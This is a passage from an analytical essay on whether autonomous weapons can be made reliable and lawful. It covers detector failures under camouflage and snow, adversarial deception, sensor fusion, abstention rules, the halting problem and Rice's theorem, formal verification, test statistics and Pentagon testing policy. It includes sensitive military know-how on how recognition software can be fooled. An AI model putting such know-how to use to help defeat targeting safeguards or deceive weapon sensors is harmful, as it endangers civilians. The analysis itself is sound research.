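In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch organisation TNO trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. They scored it by mean average precision, a scale from 0 to 100 that reflects how well a detector both identifies and locates vehicles. It scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on vehicles under branches, nets or *multi-spectral* camouflage, which is designed to work against several kinds of sensor. The photographs were close-ups in which the vehicle was usually still easy to see, so the detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart.

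The researchers then used an AI image editor to paint camouflage onto some of the training pictures. The score on camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9, and the score on the others did not fall. This recovered a little under half of the drop, even though the detector's training set contained no real photographs of camouflaged vehicles.

The remedy depended on knowing what the camouflage would look like. The editor could paint branches and nets convincingly, but it painted multi-spectral camouflage poorly, and training the detector on those images lowered its average score on real multi-spectral camouflage from 75.4 to 70.9. After the researchers tuned the editor on 14 pairs of pictures, the score rose to 76.5. These are small differences on 69 test photographs, but they illustrate why developers can prepare a detector more easily for a shift they have already seen.

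*RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) reports a similar result for drones with infrared cameras. Infrared images made from colour ones improved detection in new places, but real infrared images from those places worked better.

Weather can also cancel most of the benefit of training. For *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, another TNO team, added increasing amounts of artificial rain and snow to photographs of 18 types of military vehicle. A general-purpose model identified 55.6 percent of the vehicles correctly in clear pictures, and a short round of training on military vehicles raised this to 88.0 percent. Averaged over all levels of snow, the trained model kept only 36 percent of its accuracy on clear pictures and the original kept 54 percent, so they were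 right about 32 and 30 percent of the time.

A much larger model did better without special training. It scored 88.5 percent on clear pictures and averaged about 63 percent on snowy ones. The snow was small grey dots on photographs, so these figures may not match real snowfall, but they support the view that the size of the problem depends on engineering.

### Mistakes missing from the list

Developers knew about snow and camouflage before they ran these tests. The premise about unlisted mistakes concerns cases that a test leaves out, and *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection* (2026) shows how large such a gap can be. The paper tests software that analyses radio signals to detect a link between a drone and its hand controller. In an ordinary test, the software confirmed 59 of 60 real links and rejected all 20 recordings of background signals. When a controller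 was transmitting without a drone, it wrongly reported a link in 30 of 60 recordings.

The ordinary test did not show that anything was missing, and a weapon's developers are in the same position with whatever they have not thought of.

### Deliberate deception

An enemy can create a distribution shift on purpose by hiding real targets or making other things resemble them. The weapon then misses real targets or wastes munitions on false ones. If a false target is a civilian object or is near civilians, striking it can kill people.

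Deception also makes test results less informative. A 2 percent error rate in testing is an average over objects that nobody selected to confuse the software. An enemy who learns what confuses it can present such objects more often, and the error rate may then be far higher. The ICRC says that machine learning's vulnerability to such tricks worsens the basic problems of predictability and reliability.

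Human gunners also fire at decoys, so a machine that can be deceived is not necessarily worse than a person. But munitions of the same model usually carry the same software, so a trick that works against one will probably work against the others until engineers update that software.

### More sensors and stricter thresholds

Defenders of built-in safeguards can reply that a weapon can use more than one sensor. If the classifier in the illustration used a camera, engineers could add a second classifier that used heat and had the same error rates, and let the munition attack only when both agreed. If their errors were independent, both would wrongly flag only 0.04 percent of non-targets (2 percent of 2 percent) and still identify about 90 percent of real targets.

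Engineers could instead raise the threshold on the single classifier. Suppose it then flagged 0.2 percent of other objects and 80 percent of real targets. The table compares these options, again with invented figures:

| Arrangement | Real targets caught | Errors among flagged objects, 50 targets in 1,000 | Errors among flagged objects, 10 targets in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 95% | 29% | 68% |
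| One classifier, stricter threshold | 80% | 5% | 20% |
| Two classifiers, independent errors | 90% | 0.8% | 4% |
| Two classifiers, a quarter of false flags shared | 90% | 10% | 35% |

Both replies are strong. In the quiet valley, two independent sensors cut the share of errors from 68 percent to 4 percent, though they miss a few targets. The last row shows how much this reduction depends on independence. If a quarter of the objects that fool the camera also fool the heat sensor, perhaps because a tractor has a large warm engine as well as a tank-like outline, the share of errors rises to 35 percent even though both sensors are working normally.

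The software that combines the sensors can also undo the benefit of having independent ones. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) describes a prototype with several kinds of drone detector. In one trial on background noise, three detectors correctly reported that there was no drone, but the prototype produced a threat score of 0.68 because the combining software had treated their confidence that there was no drone as evidence that there was one. The developers found and corrected the fault, but adding more detectors would not have prevented it.

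The extra misses from a stricter threshold can also lead to deaths, because a tank that the munition passes over may later shell a town. The figures in the second row hold only where engineers measured them. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* points out that two detectors with thresholds set in familiar conditions had no guaranteed miss rate after conditions changed. Engineers can check for this problem by testing the fixed threshold on outside recordings, as the acoustic drone project does, but the recordings need to resemble conditions in the place of use.

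### Holding fire when in doubt

A weapon can also abstain from doubtful cases. In the research on drone controllers, after training that included the controller-only recordings, an ordinary rule detected 90 percent of real links but falsely confirmed 35 percent of the recordings without a drone. A stricter rule that let the software defer cut false confirmations to 5 percent, but it also cut detections to 40 percent and deferred 42 percent of all cases.

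Nearly all of this performance loss came from one of the three drone models. For the other two, the software already detected 97.5 percent of links with 2.5 percent false confirmations, and the stricter rule changed nothing. Abstention therefore reduces performance substantially only when the software can't tell two things apart.

It also works only if the software's output reflects its uncertainty. Shaya trained a network on 40 vehicle types but left out pictures of ten of them from one viewing angle. When that angle was 45 degrees from the nearest training angle, the network correctly named those ten from the missing angle only 9 percent of the time. In 89.5 percent of cases, it named one of the 30 types it had seen from that angle. Shaya calls these misidentifications confident, although the reported results count only the names the network gave, not its confidence scores. A weapon's software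 could similarly mistake an unfamiliar civilian vehicle for a familiar military one.

Some software tries to flag objects it does not recognize. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) argue in *FindMeIfYouCan* that the usual tests of this ability obscure cases in which a detector ignores an unknown object. That would matter for the governor's collateral damage estimator, which cannot count a person the sensors did not detect.

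Shaya proposes a way to abstain without relying on the score. The radar's viewing angle is always known, so a program can compare it with the angles in the training images and refer the image to an analyst if the gap is too large. Engineers could do the same with the season or the type of terrain. This is one of the best answers to distribution shift because it does not require the classifier to detect that an image is unlike its training data, but it covers only the differences that someone thought to record.

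### Taking another look

Arkin's group suggested that a robot could move to get a better view when its certainty was too low. Repeated views remove some errors. *SAFARI* (2026) tested a robot that inspects dangerous sites. The robot's detector gave such low scores, even to objects in plain view, that the researchers set the threshold at 0.12. The robot marked an object on its map only after several sightings, which removed most stray errors.

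The robot still mistook the rubble of a collapsed building for a human. It also correctly identified only 50 percent of the planted objects there, compared with 80 percent on a road and around a tank, because objects in the rubble stood out less from their background. More sightings help when an error is momentary, but they don't help when an object keeps looking like something else.

A new viewpoint can make recognition worse. Shaya's networks were right 71 to 89 percent of the time at angles they had trained on. Their accuracy averaged 57 percent at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. A munition that climbed for a steeper view of a vehicle it was unsure about might therefore reach an angle at which its software performs badly. Engineers can prevent this by collecting enough training pictures from every angle at which the munition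 may fly. Manoeuvring also uses fuel and gives the enemy more time to shoot the munition down.

### Narrow target profiles

The most successful way to deal with sensor errors is to give the weapon an easier task. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 49 existing autonomous weapons in a study that the ICRC cites. Such weapons generally look for narrowly defined objects, like incoming missiles.

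A ship's anti-missile gun can use a target profile based on speed and course. Its radar measures both directly, and no fishing boat approaches a ship at 600 metres a second, whatever its colour or the weather. This makes q in the formula close to zero, so few flagged objects are errors even when the base rate is low. Suppose there were 10 missiles among 1,000 objects, and the gun caught 95 percent of missiles and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 other objects. Only about 0.1 percent of flagged objects would then be errors. The assumption that Arkin's group made is reasonable for this kind of weapon, although Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

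Matching sensor readings to a target profile works when lawful targets have a measurable property that civilian objects lack. A radar's signal is such a property, though it does not reveal whether civilians are nearby. Tanks are harder to identify, because a profile loose enough to catch a camouflaged tank may also match a tractor. People are harder still, because a soldier who has just surrendered may register almost the same size, shape and body heat as before, even though the law now forbids attacking him.

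## Whether lawful behaviour can be specified, proved or tested in advance

Even if the munition over the valley had perfect sensors, its designers would still have to write down which attacks are lawful, prove that the software follows these rules, and test how it behaves. Premise 3 of the argument for a lasting limit is that rules, proofs and tests cover only what their authors modelled or sampled.

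### What a coded rule loses

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to each attack separately. A weapon with a good record over a year can therefore still make an unlawful attack.

Some legal rules are easy to code. For example, a rule against bombing hospitals can mostly be coded as a list of hospitals and their coordinates. Other rules are harder to code because they depend on what people are doing and why.

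*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* explains that a bridge or power station that civilians also use is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage. A bridge may meet both conditions when an enemy brigade is about to cross it and neither two days later, after the brigade has taken another road, but a target profile for bridges contains nothing about the brigade's plans.

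Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A driver who brings shells to a gun in action generally does so, while a worker in the factory that made the shells does not. Both may wear the same clothes and lift the same crates, but the legal difference is how directly their work leads to harm, which a camera cannot measure.

Surrender has no fixed list of gestures. A programmer might write HandsRaised AND WeaponDropped, but this formula misses a wounded man who can lift only one arm and a tank crew who hang a white sheet from the turret. The programmer can add both cases, but someone will still surrender in a way the formula doesn't cover.

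Proportionality depends on the military advantage of a particular attack, but Arkin's group replaced the judgement of that advantage with a table of five levels of military necessity. If "low" damage means up to three civilian deaths and the table allows low damage for any convoy, it permits the same three deaths whether the convoy carries fuel for tomorrow's offensive or mattresses for a barracks. A commander might think the deaths excessive in the second case. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) says that people must weigh a system's results in the current situation, and that this will probably involve human control in most cases.

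Designers could add columns to the table for the cargo, the timing and the alternatives to an attack. Each column would fix some wrong answers, but someone would have to fill it in before launch. Even simple systems become complicated this way. Dennis and Fisher mention a care robot that weighs eight ethical features, such as minimising harm and respecting the patient's autonomy, and whose rules divide its options into 13 regions. Dennis and Fisher suspect that such a system can at best choose the right outcome most of the time, because philosophers have not agreed on a framework for morality.

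### A rule that looked right

People can also write a rule they understand and approve, and still get a result none of them wanted. Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe such a case in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*. They programmed a simulated smart home with the principle of double effect, an idea from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. Among other things, the principle forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one.

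In the scenario, a fire breaks out in the dark. The home can turn on the lights and tell people to leave. The programmers gave the lights a value of −1, because they use electricity, and people's safety a value of +10. Turning on the lights and evacuating totals +9, so the programmers expected the home to do both.

People could leave only if they could see, and they could see only if the lights were on. Because the lights had a negative value, the program ruled out using them as a bad means to a good end, and the home did not evacuate anyone.

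Every line of the scenario was short and sensible, and Dennis and Fisher argue that many people would have approved it. The developers could not agree on how to repair it, although they now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a later consequence of the lights rather than a means to the evacuation. Such errors are a problem for safeguards that rely on a person's approval of the rules. Arkin's responsibility advisor, for example, requires an operator to read and accept each obligation to fire, but the operator can understand every obligation and still fail to see what they imply together.

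Developers can look for such errors by running the rules on scenarios where the right answer is agreed. Dennis and Fisher tried to verify that the home would always evacuate people during a fire, by day or night and under any other conditions. Such checks are worth making, but they cover only the scenarios someone has thought of.

### Refusing doubtful cases

A defender of the governor can reply that it needs only a rule broad enough to cover every surrender, not a complete theory of surrender, even if the rule also covers many soldiers who are still fighting. One such rule, "never attack a person", is easy to program. The law also favours caution, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

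Holding fire in doubtful cases works well for a weapon that attacks only missiles or warships far from civilians, because such cases are rare. It works badly in an infantry battle. Suppose 100 enemy soldiers are in view and two are trying to surrender. A rule broad enough to protect both might cover anyone who is lying down, standing still or holding no visible weapon, and that could be 60 of the 100. The weapon would spare the two, but also 58 soldiers whom it could lawfully attack. An enemy who discovered the rule could protect the other 40 by telling them to lie down.

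The governor can also refuse only cases that look doubtful on its evidence. The three farmers on their tractors scored 0.93 as an enemy convoy, so a rule to refuse doubtful cases would not have saved them.

Refusing can also do harm. The smart home refused, and in a real fire people might have died. If a village depends on the munition to stop an approaching tank, the villagers suffer if it doesn't fire. The reply succeeds against unlawful attacks that fall inside a broad rule, but it leaves a weapon that may fail to fire when someone needs it to.

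### Four trolley cases

Some critics argue that a perfectly ethical machine is mathematically impossible. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) starts from the *trolley problem*, a thought experiment in which someone can divert a runaway railway vehicle. It then changes the story in steps, removing one excuse for a wrong choice each time.

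In the opening case, a trolley is heading for a group of children, and diverting it would severely injure some workmen instead. Nobody can blame a machine for its choice here, because there is no right answer.

In the next case, the trolley is heading for an empty track, but a villain stands ready to send it towards the workmen. An observer can stop her only by shooting her. Unknown to the observer, she is about to change her mind, so the shot would be needless. This case has a right answer, but it depends on a decision she has not made yet.

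The next version of the case does not depend on what the villain will decide. She is already pulling the lever, but the switch has rusted solid and the trolley will not move onto the other track. The right answer is again to hold fire, and the only fact the observer lacks is that the switch is stuck.

In the last case, the villain claims to have reformed and has built an automatic controller for the switch. She delivers it in person along with its complete program. A robot must detain her if the program would ever send a train onto a track where people are working, and release her if it never would. The program is deterministic and the robot can read every line, so it has all the facts. Englert and colleagues prove that no robot controlled by a computer program can make the right choice for every program she might have written.

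### The halting problem

The proof rests on a 1936 result by the mathematician Alan Turing. Some programs finish, while others get stuck in a loop and run forever. The *halting problem* is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop.

Running the program settles whether it stops only if it does stop, because a program still running after a year might stop the next day. Even for the short halving-and-tripling procedure, nobody has proved that it reaches 1 from every starting number.

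Turing showed that no program can solve the halting problem in all cases. Suppose someone had written such a program, called Judge. It reads the text of any program together with an input, and always answers correctly either "stops" or "runs forever". A programmer could then use Judge to build another program, called Contrary, which works as follows:

1. Read the text of a program.
2. Ask Judge whether that program stops when its input is its own text.
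3. If Judge answers "stops", loop forever. If Judge answers "runs forever", stop.

When Contrary is given its own text as input, it loops forever if Judge outputs that it will stop, and stops if Judge outputs that it will run forever. Judge is wrong either way, so no program can always correctly determine whether a program will stop. Mathematicians call such a problem *undecidable*.

The villain's program raises a slightly different question, because a railway controller may be known to finish each calculation quickly. The robot must determine whether the program would ever run the instruction that diverts a train onto the closed track. Englert and colleagues prove that this is undecidable too, even if the villain truthfully promises that the program always finishes in time proportional to the length of its input.

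The proof places any program B, which may or may not stop, inside a new program A. Program A counts the characters in its input and runs B for that many steps. If B has stopped by then, A executes the dangerous instruction. Otherwise, A finishes harmlessly. Program A always finishes promptly, but whether it can ever execute the dangerous instruction depends on B. If B stops after a million steps, an input of a million characters triggers the instruction. If B never stops, no input does. A robot that could always tell whether the instruction would run could therefore solve the halting problem.

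Blanchard and colleagues cite *Rice's theorem*, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in the 1950s and which generalises this. For any property of a program's results that some programs have and others lack, no program can decide for all programs which ones have it.

"Never orders an attack on a hospital" is a property of this kind. Suppose a checker could decide it for every program. A programmer could write a weapon controller that runs B, without any outward effect, and then orders an attack on a hospital. The controller would break the rule if and only if B stops, so the checker would again have solved the halting problem.

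### What undecidability leaves open

Englert and colleagues give a military version of the last trolley case. Terrorists have tampered with the software of self-driving cars to make whole convoys crash. Army drones land on suspicious vehicles, read their programs, and must use deadly force if and only if a program is malicious. The same proof shows that in some cases the drones will decide wrongly or never reach a decision. Englert and colleagues conclude that lethal autonomous weapons cannot always act morally, even when a right choice exists, and support a ban.

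The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion about weapons goes beyond what the proof establishes. The drone in the story has to judge other people's programs, whereas an ordinary munition identifies vehicles from images. Its errors in identifying tractors are unrelated to the halting problem.

The theorem also concerns all programs, but a weapon's engineers need to check only one, which they can choose. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that some programs are easy to judge, such as those without open-ended loops. If every loop in a program has a fixed limit, such as "repeat ten times", the program always stops. Rules like Arkin's are simpler still. If a governor's decision depends on 17 true-or-false conditions, there are only 131,072 (2¹⁷) combinations, and a computer can try them all in moments.

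Even the proof about the dangerous instruction needs inputs of unlimited length, because B might run for a billion years before it stops. A munition with fuel for forty minutes and a limited memory receives a limited amount of data, so engineers could in principle check every possible case. In practice there are too many cases, because a single megabyte of memory can be in 2 to the power of 8 million different states. Engineers can often reduce the number by simplifying the program.

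The railway company can instead refuse to install any controller that comes without a proof of safety. Finding a proof may take months, but a computer can check a finished one mechanically. The company would reject some harmless controllers, but undecidability would never lead it to install a dangerous one. Englert and colleagues recommend nearly the same approach for intelligent machines. They want producers to supply a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification.

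They also admit that the hard cases may be rare and artificial, and that even defining "most" programs is difficult. They worry that governments could misuse the theorem to excuse a war crime as "an unfortunate yet provably unavoidable exception".

Undecidability gives premise 3 little support. It shows that no machine can vet every possible program, but a weapon does not have to contain such a machine. An argument for the premise must also apply to simple, checkable programs.

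### What a proof about an agent covers

*Formal verification* uses mathematics to show that a system meets a written specification. Dennis, Fisher and their colleagues have spent years applying it to autonomous machines, and their work shows what engineers can and cannot prove.

They study *agents*, which in this case are programs with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. An agent on a rescue robot might hold the belief "a person is trapped here", adopt the goal of freeing the person, and select a plan that its programmers wrote for this purpose. In Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, the central step is to change the statement that engineers try to prove. The obvious statement about safety is

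□ ¬bad

The box means "at all future moments", so this says that nothing bad ever happens. They replace it with

□ B ¬bad

where B means "the agent believes". The agent may never be in a state where it believes that something bad is happening. In practice, this means that it never deliberately chooses an option that it believes to be unsafe.

To prove such a statement, the researchers list every kind of information the agent can receive from its sensors. A model checker then gives the agent every combination of these inputs, including strange ones, and follows each decision that could result. For the rescue robot, they might check that whenever it believes it has found a trapped person, it eventually either believes the person is free or intends to free them.

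The checker can examine a simplified model of the program or the program itself. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) explains that checking the program itself requires finding every possible execution. This is typically much slower, but it avoids the risk that the model differs from the code. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends checking the program itself for robots in dangerous places, because this covers the code that will run during operation, and engineers can do it beforehand without slowing the robot. They could also translate the proved statements into ordinary language, so people without mathematical training can compare them with what they wanted.

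These proofs hold whatever information the agent receives, so even an enemy who controls every sensor cannot make it choose an action that it believes is forbidden. But the enemy can change what it believes. Suppose engineers prove that the munition never attacks when it believes that civilians are within 100 metres. The munition can still attack the three farmers without contradicting the proof, because it believes they are soldiers.

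Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees cover the system's decisions and not its effects on the world. They consider it impossible to verify an autonomous system completely together with its surroundings. Engineers would need a model of those surroundings. A coarse model may be far from reality, while a detailed one may be too complex to analyse. Both contain assumptions that their users, and even their makers, may not notice.

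A program can also be proved to follow rules that are themselves wrong. In one project that Dennis and Fisher describe, a robot compared possible tasks using the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third. The checker tried every combination of rankings for two or three tasks and confirmed that the robot would sacrifice itself only if every other task broke one of the higher laws. This showed that the program followed Asimov's laws, but not that a robot should follow them.

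In their work on emergency plans for an unmanned aircraft, the researchers used scenarios to check the rules themselves. The aircraft might have up to four places to land: an empty field, a field with people in it, a field with overhead power lines, or an empty public road. The checker went through every combination of available places and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would land on the road only if it had no empty field. A proof can't come closer than this to showing that the rules are right, and this one covers only the four kinds of landing place that the researchers listed.

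*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends that designers assign a machine's high-level decisions to symbolic components of this kind, so that engineers can verify them. This is the practical answer to Rice's theorem, but it does not extend to the trained component that labels the tank. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) reports that one tool verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 artificial neurons. Computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers. Tools may eventually verify larger networks, but engineers would still have no formula that defines "tank" to verify them against. Engineers can prove that a slight change in brightness will not alter the label on a given picture, but they cannot prove that the label is right.

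A proof can show that a program meets a specification, but a person has to decide whether the specification and the model behind it match the real world. Premise 3 therefore holds for proofs, and this reason does not depend on undecidability.

### The rule of three

Tests involve the real world, or at least a part of it, but they can establish only so much. Suppose a munition makes n test flights without attacking a wrong target, and the flights are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of n flights without a failure is

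(1 − p)ⁿ

Testers want the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this clean record. By convention, they choose the rate at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5 percent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The table applies it to test flights of forty minutes each:

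| Flights without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence | Flying time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 20 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 200 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2,000 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 hours |

The last row amounts to more than two years of continuous flying. If one failure occurs, testers need about 474 flights instead of 300 to claim a failure rate below 1 percent.

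The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be much lower. A munition that passed 300 flights might fail only once in a million flights, but 300 flights are too few to show this. The 95 percent means that if testers use the rule on many weapons, the limit will be too low for at most about 5 percent of them.

Test flights can easily fail to be independent. Suppose the testers make their 300 flights over the same few vehicles on ten days, 30 flights a day. If the light and the state of the ground determine whether the software works, each day's 30 flights all succeed or all fail. The testers then have only ten independent results, and the highest failure rate compatible with those results is about 26 percent.

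### Why war differs from the test range

The rule of three also assumes that test flights resemble wartime flights. Suppose the munition never fails over green fields but attacks a wrong target on 20 percent of flights over snow. All 300 test flights take place in summer, and the testers report an error rate below 1 percent. If a fifth of wartime flights are over snow, the actual rate is 4 percent, and more summer tests would make the testers more confident in the wrong figure.

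Testers can add a condition such as snow once they think of it, but an enemy makes it hard to know which other conditions to add. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, warns that competition with China could tempt the armed forces to field AI too quickly. They would then discover in battle, where "the adversary always gets a vote", that some systems do not work as intended.

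Civilian engineers can often test a few points and estimate what happens between them. If a bridge holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes, it will hold 15. Such estimates are less reliable for trained components, because a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output. The Department of Defense guidebook sets out the view of the department's AI office that current methods are insufficient because they assume a few test points can predict performance. It advises testers to spread test points more widely and more densely than the standard methods would.

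Choosing test pictures also involves a compromise. A good score on pictures that closely resemble the training pictures reveals little about how the software will perform in new conditions, but if the pictures are very different, the software may fail without teaching the testers anything useful. The guidebook says that ways of measuring this similarity are still being researched. It adds that there are generally no accepted measures for comparing test data with the conditions in which a weapon will operate, and that experts will probably have to use their judgement.

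Test results can become outdated even if the weapon stays the same. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* points out that legal definitions may change. If lawyers narrow the class of vehicles an army may attack, some of the pictures that testers marked as correct hits would now count as errors.

### Updates and learning in the field

A software update makes a weapon different from the one that was tested. Suppose version 1 of the munition passed 30,000 test flights, and developers then retrained its recognition component on pictures of snow to make version 2. Strictly speaking, version 2 has not passed any test flights.

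Engineers can reuse some of the earlier work by running version 2 on pictures recorded during version 1's flights. This takes hours instead of years and reveals many new mistakes. But if the developers also trained version 2 on those pictures, a good score on them proves little. The recordings also don't show what version 2 would have seen if it had turned left where version 1 turned right.

A proof can remain valid after an update that makes earlier test results unreliable. If the governor's rules and code have not changed, the proof that it obeys those rules still holds, whatever controller the engineers attach. They would still have to test any new recognition component, because the governor relies on it for evidence.

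This kind of testing cannot work if each munition keeps learning in the field, because a hundred munitions that learn in a hundred different valleys become a hundred different versions, each with almost no test record. Blanchard and colleagues note that learning from past encounters may improve a weapon's performance while making it less predictable overall. Developers can avoid this by freezing the software before launch, but a frozen weapon slowly becomes less effective as the enemy changes tactics. The Department of Defense recommends measuring performance continuously after a system enters service and setting limits in advance that trigger an intervention when performance drops.

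### Simulation, staged fielding and safety cases

Engineers have good replies to the rule of three, and the most obvious is simulation. A computer can run 30,000 virtual missions overnight, including some too dangerous to try with a real weapon. The guidebook quotes a plan from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, to explore thousands of cases in simulation and then use live tests to check that the real system behaves the same way in the extreme cases.

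Simulation is very good at finding failures. If one virtual mission in 10,000 ends with an attack on a bus, engineers can study that mission and repair the fault. Simulation provides weaker evidence that no failures remain. Suppose 30,000 virtual missions all succeed, but the simulator leaves out a condition that occurs on one real flight in 50 and always makes the software fail. The software will then fail on at least 2 percent of real flights, even though its failure rate in the simulator is below 1 in 10,000.

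The guidebook warns that unknown features missing from a simulation are especially dangerous for trained components, which may react to details that people would ignore. It says current simulations are not yet ready for testing AI under realistic mission conditions. It adds that if a simple built-in monitor or governor supervises a trained component, engineers may need a highly accurate simulation only for the monitor and can use a rougher one for the component. That would cut the work considerably, provided the monitor covers the failure in question.

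*Staged fielding* deals with the problem that tests do not resemble real use. The armed forces give the weapon to a few units, or switch on only some of its functions, and extend its use if it performs well. Fifty supervised flights without a failure in a real conflict are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6 percent. This limit is loose, but it comes from actual use. However, people near those flights bear the risk, and the enemy may adapt before the next stage.

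Engineers can also combine their evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the munition, the main claim might be that it will not strike outside the valley. The argument for that claim would use the measured fuel consumption, the proof that the geofence code is correct, tests of the position receiver, and the assumption that nobody is sending false signals. Engineers do not need 30,000 flights to support the claim, because no single item has to support all of it.

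A safety case also lets a commander read its assumptions, so if intelligence reports a jammer nearby, he knows which part of the argument has failed. The guidebook suggests using such arguments, which it calls assurance cases, to define a set of possible failure modes when a few test points cannot predict performance. But the set contains only failures that someone has considered, so premise 3 applies to safety cases as well.

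Together, these methods can reduce untested behaviour far more than test flights alone can. They work best on a frozen system with a narrow task, and worst on one that changes every month and faces an inventive enemy.

### Testing at the Pentagon

The Pentagon has been revising its testing methods. In 2023 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that the Department of the Air Force could not yet successfully incorporate AI into its systems and needed much better testing. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook says that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because their outputs are unpredictable, they are sensitive to small changes and developers change them quickly.

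The guidebook treats programs that follow human-written rules as ordinary software, for which standard testing is adequate. The rules in an ethical governor would fall into this category. The guidebook reported that the Pentagon had not yet published procedures for formally validating models that learn from data.

*Safe and Effective*, a March 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors shared, validated simulation tools. It also recommends that contracts require suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI, so that testers do not overlook "hidden AI". The report proposes turning broad principles such as equitability into quantities that testers can measure. This again raises the problem of specification, and the report says the measures are likely to differ between types of system.

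In December 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, compared the Pentagon's test policies with leading practices in product development. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that the policies were not fully consistent with four of these practices: involving testers early, testing repeatedly as a design develops, collecting users' opinions throughout, and using *digital twins*, detailed virtual copies of a system. GAO made 13 recommendations, including one for test plans based on repeated testing with digital twins. According to GAO, the Pentagon agreed with the first recommendation and, as of March 2026, planned to revise its policies on weapon testing and systems engineering by the end of 2026.

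The Pentagon has reduced its capacity for independent testing. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered cuts to the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which checks whether weapons work before troops receive them. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office lost nearly 100 civilian posts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had weakened the office's oversight of the 173 weapon programmes on its list. The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, sometimes in fields they did not know, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings.

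Space for live tests is also limited. In its report for fiscal 2025, DOT&E calls for larger open-air ranges, partly to test unmanned systems alongside other forces.

Faster purchasing adds to the strain on testing. The middle tier of acquisition, a Pentagon route for buying weapons quickly, skips some of the traditional steps. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the test office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of programmes on this route. Two years later, its staff told GAO they were concerned that the armed services could use the route to avoid some required tests.

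## Failures between crews, machines and opposing systems

Suppose the crew over the valley launch two munitions, each programmed to attack the highest-scoring vehicle above 0.9 that the other has not already claimed. The valley contains a tank, which scores 0.97, and a tractor, which scores 0.91. A single munition would strike the tank, but when there are two, the first claims the tank and the second strikes the tractor.

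The designers added the claiming rule to stop both munitions from hitting the same tank, and it worked. The tractor's score was an ordinary classification error, harmless as long as an unclaimed tank scored higher. Testers who flew one munition at a time over valleys with tanks would not have seen this result.

Premise 4 of the argument for a lasting limit is that war produces situations that rules, proofs and tests don't cover. An inventive enemy can create such situations, but they can also arise from interactions among a weapon's parts, its crew and friendly forces, even when each does its job.

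### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that two structural features make some systems prone to such accidents, and *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) applies his theory to weapons. *Complex interactions* mean that parts affect each other in ways nobody planned or can easily see. *Tight coupling* means that one failure leads to the next so quickly that people have no time to work out what is happening. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because a system with both features will eventually have them, though they may be rare.

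His main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it was closed. When the pressure rose, a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and 20 minutes. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost $1 billion.

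Engineers could have prevented any one of these faults, but combinations of faults are harder to prevent because there are so many. A system with 100 parts that can each fail in one way has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and 161,700 possible sets of three.

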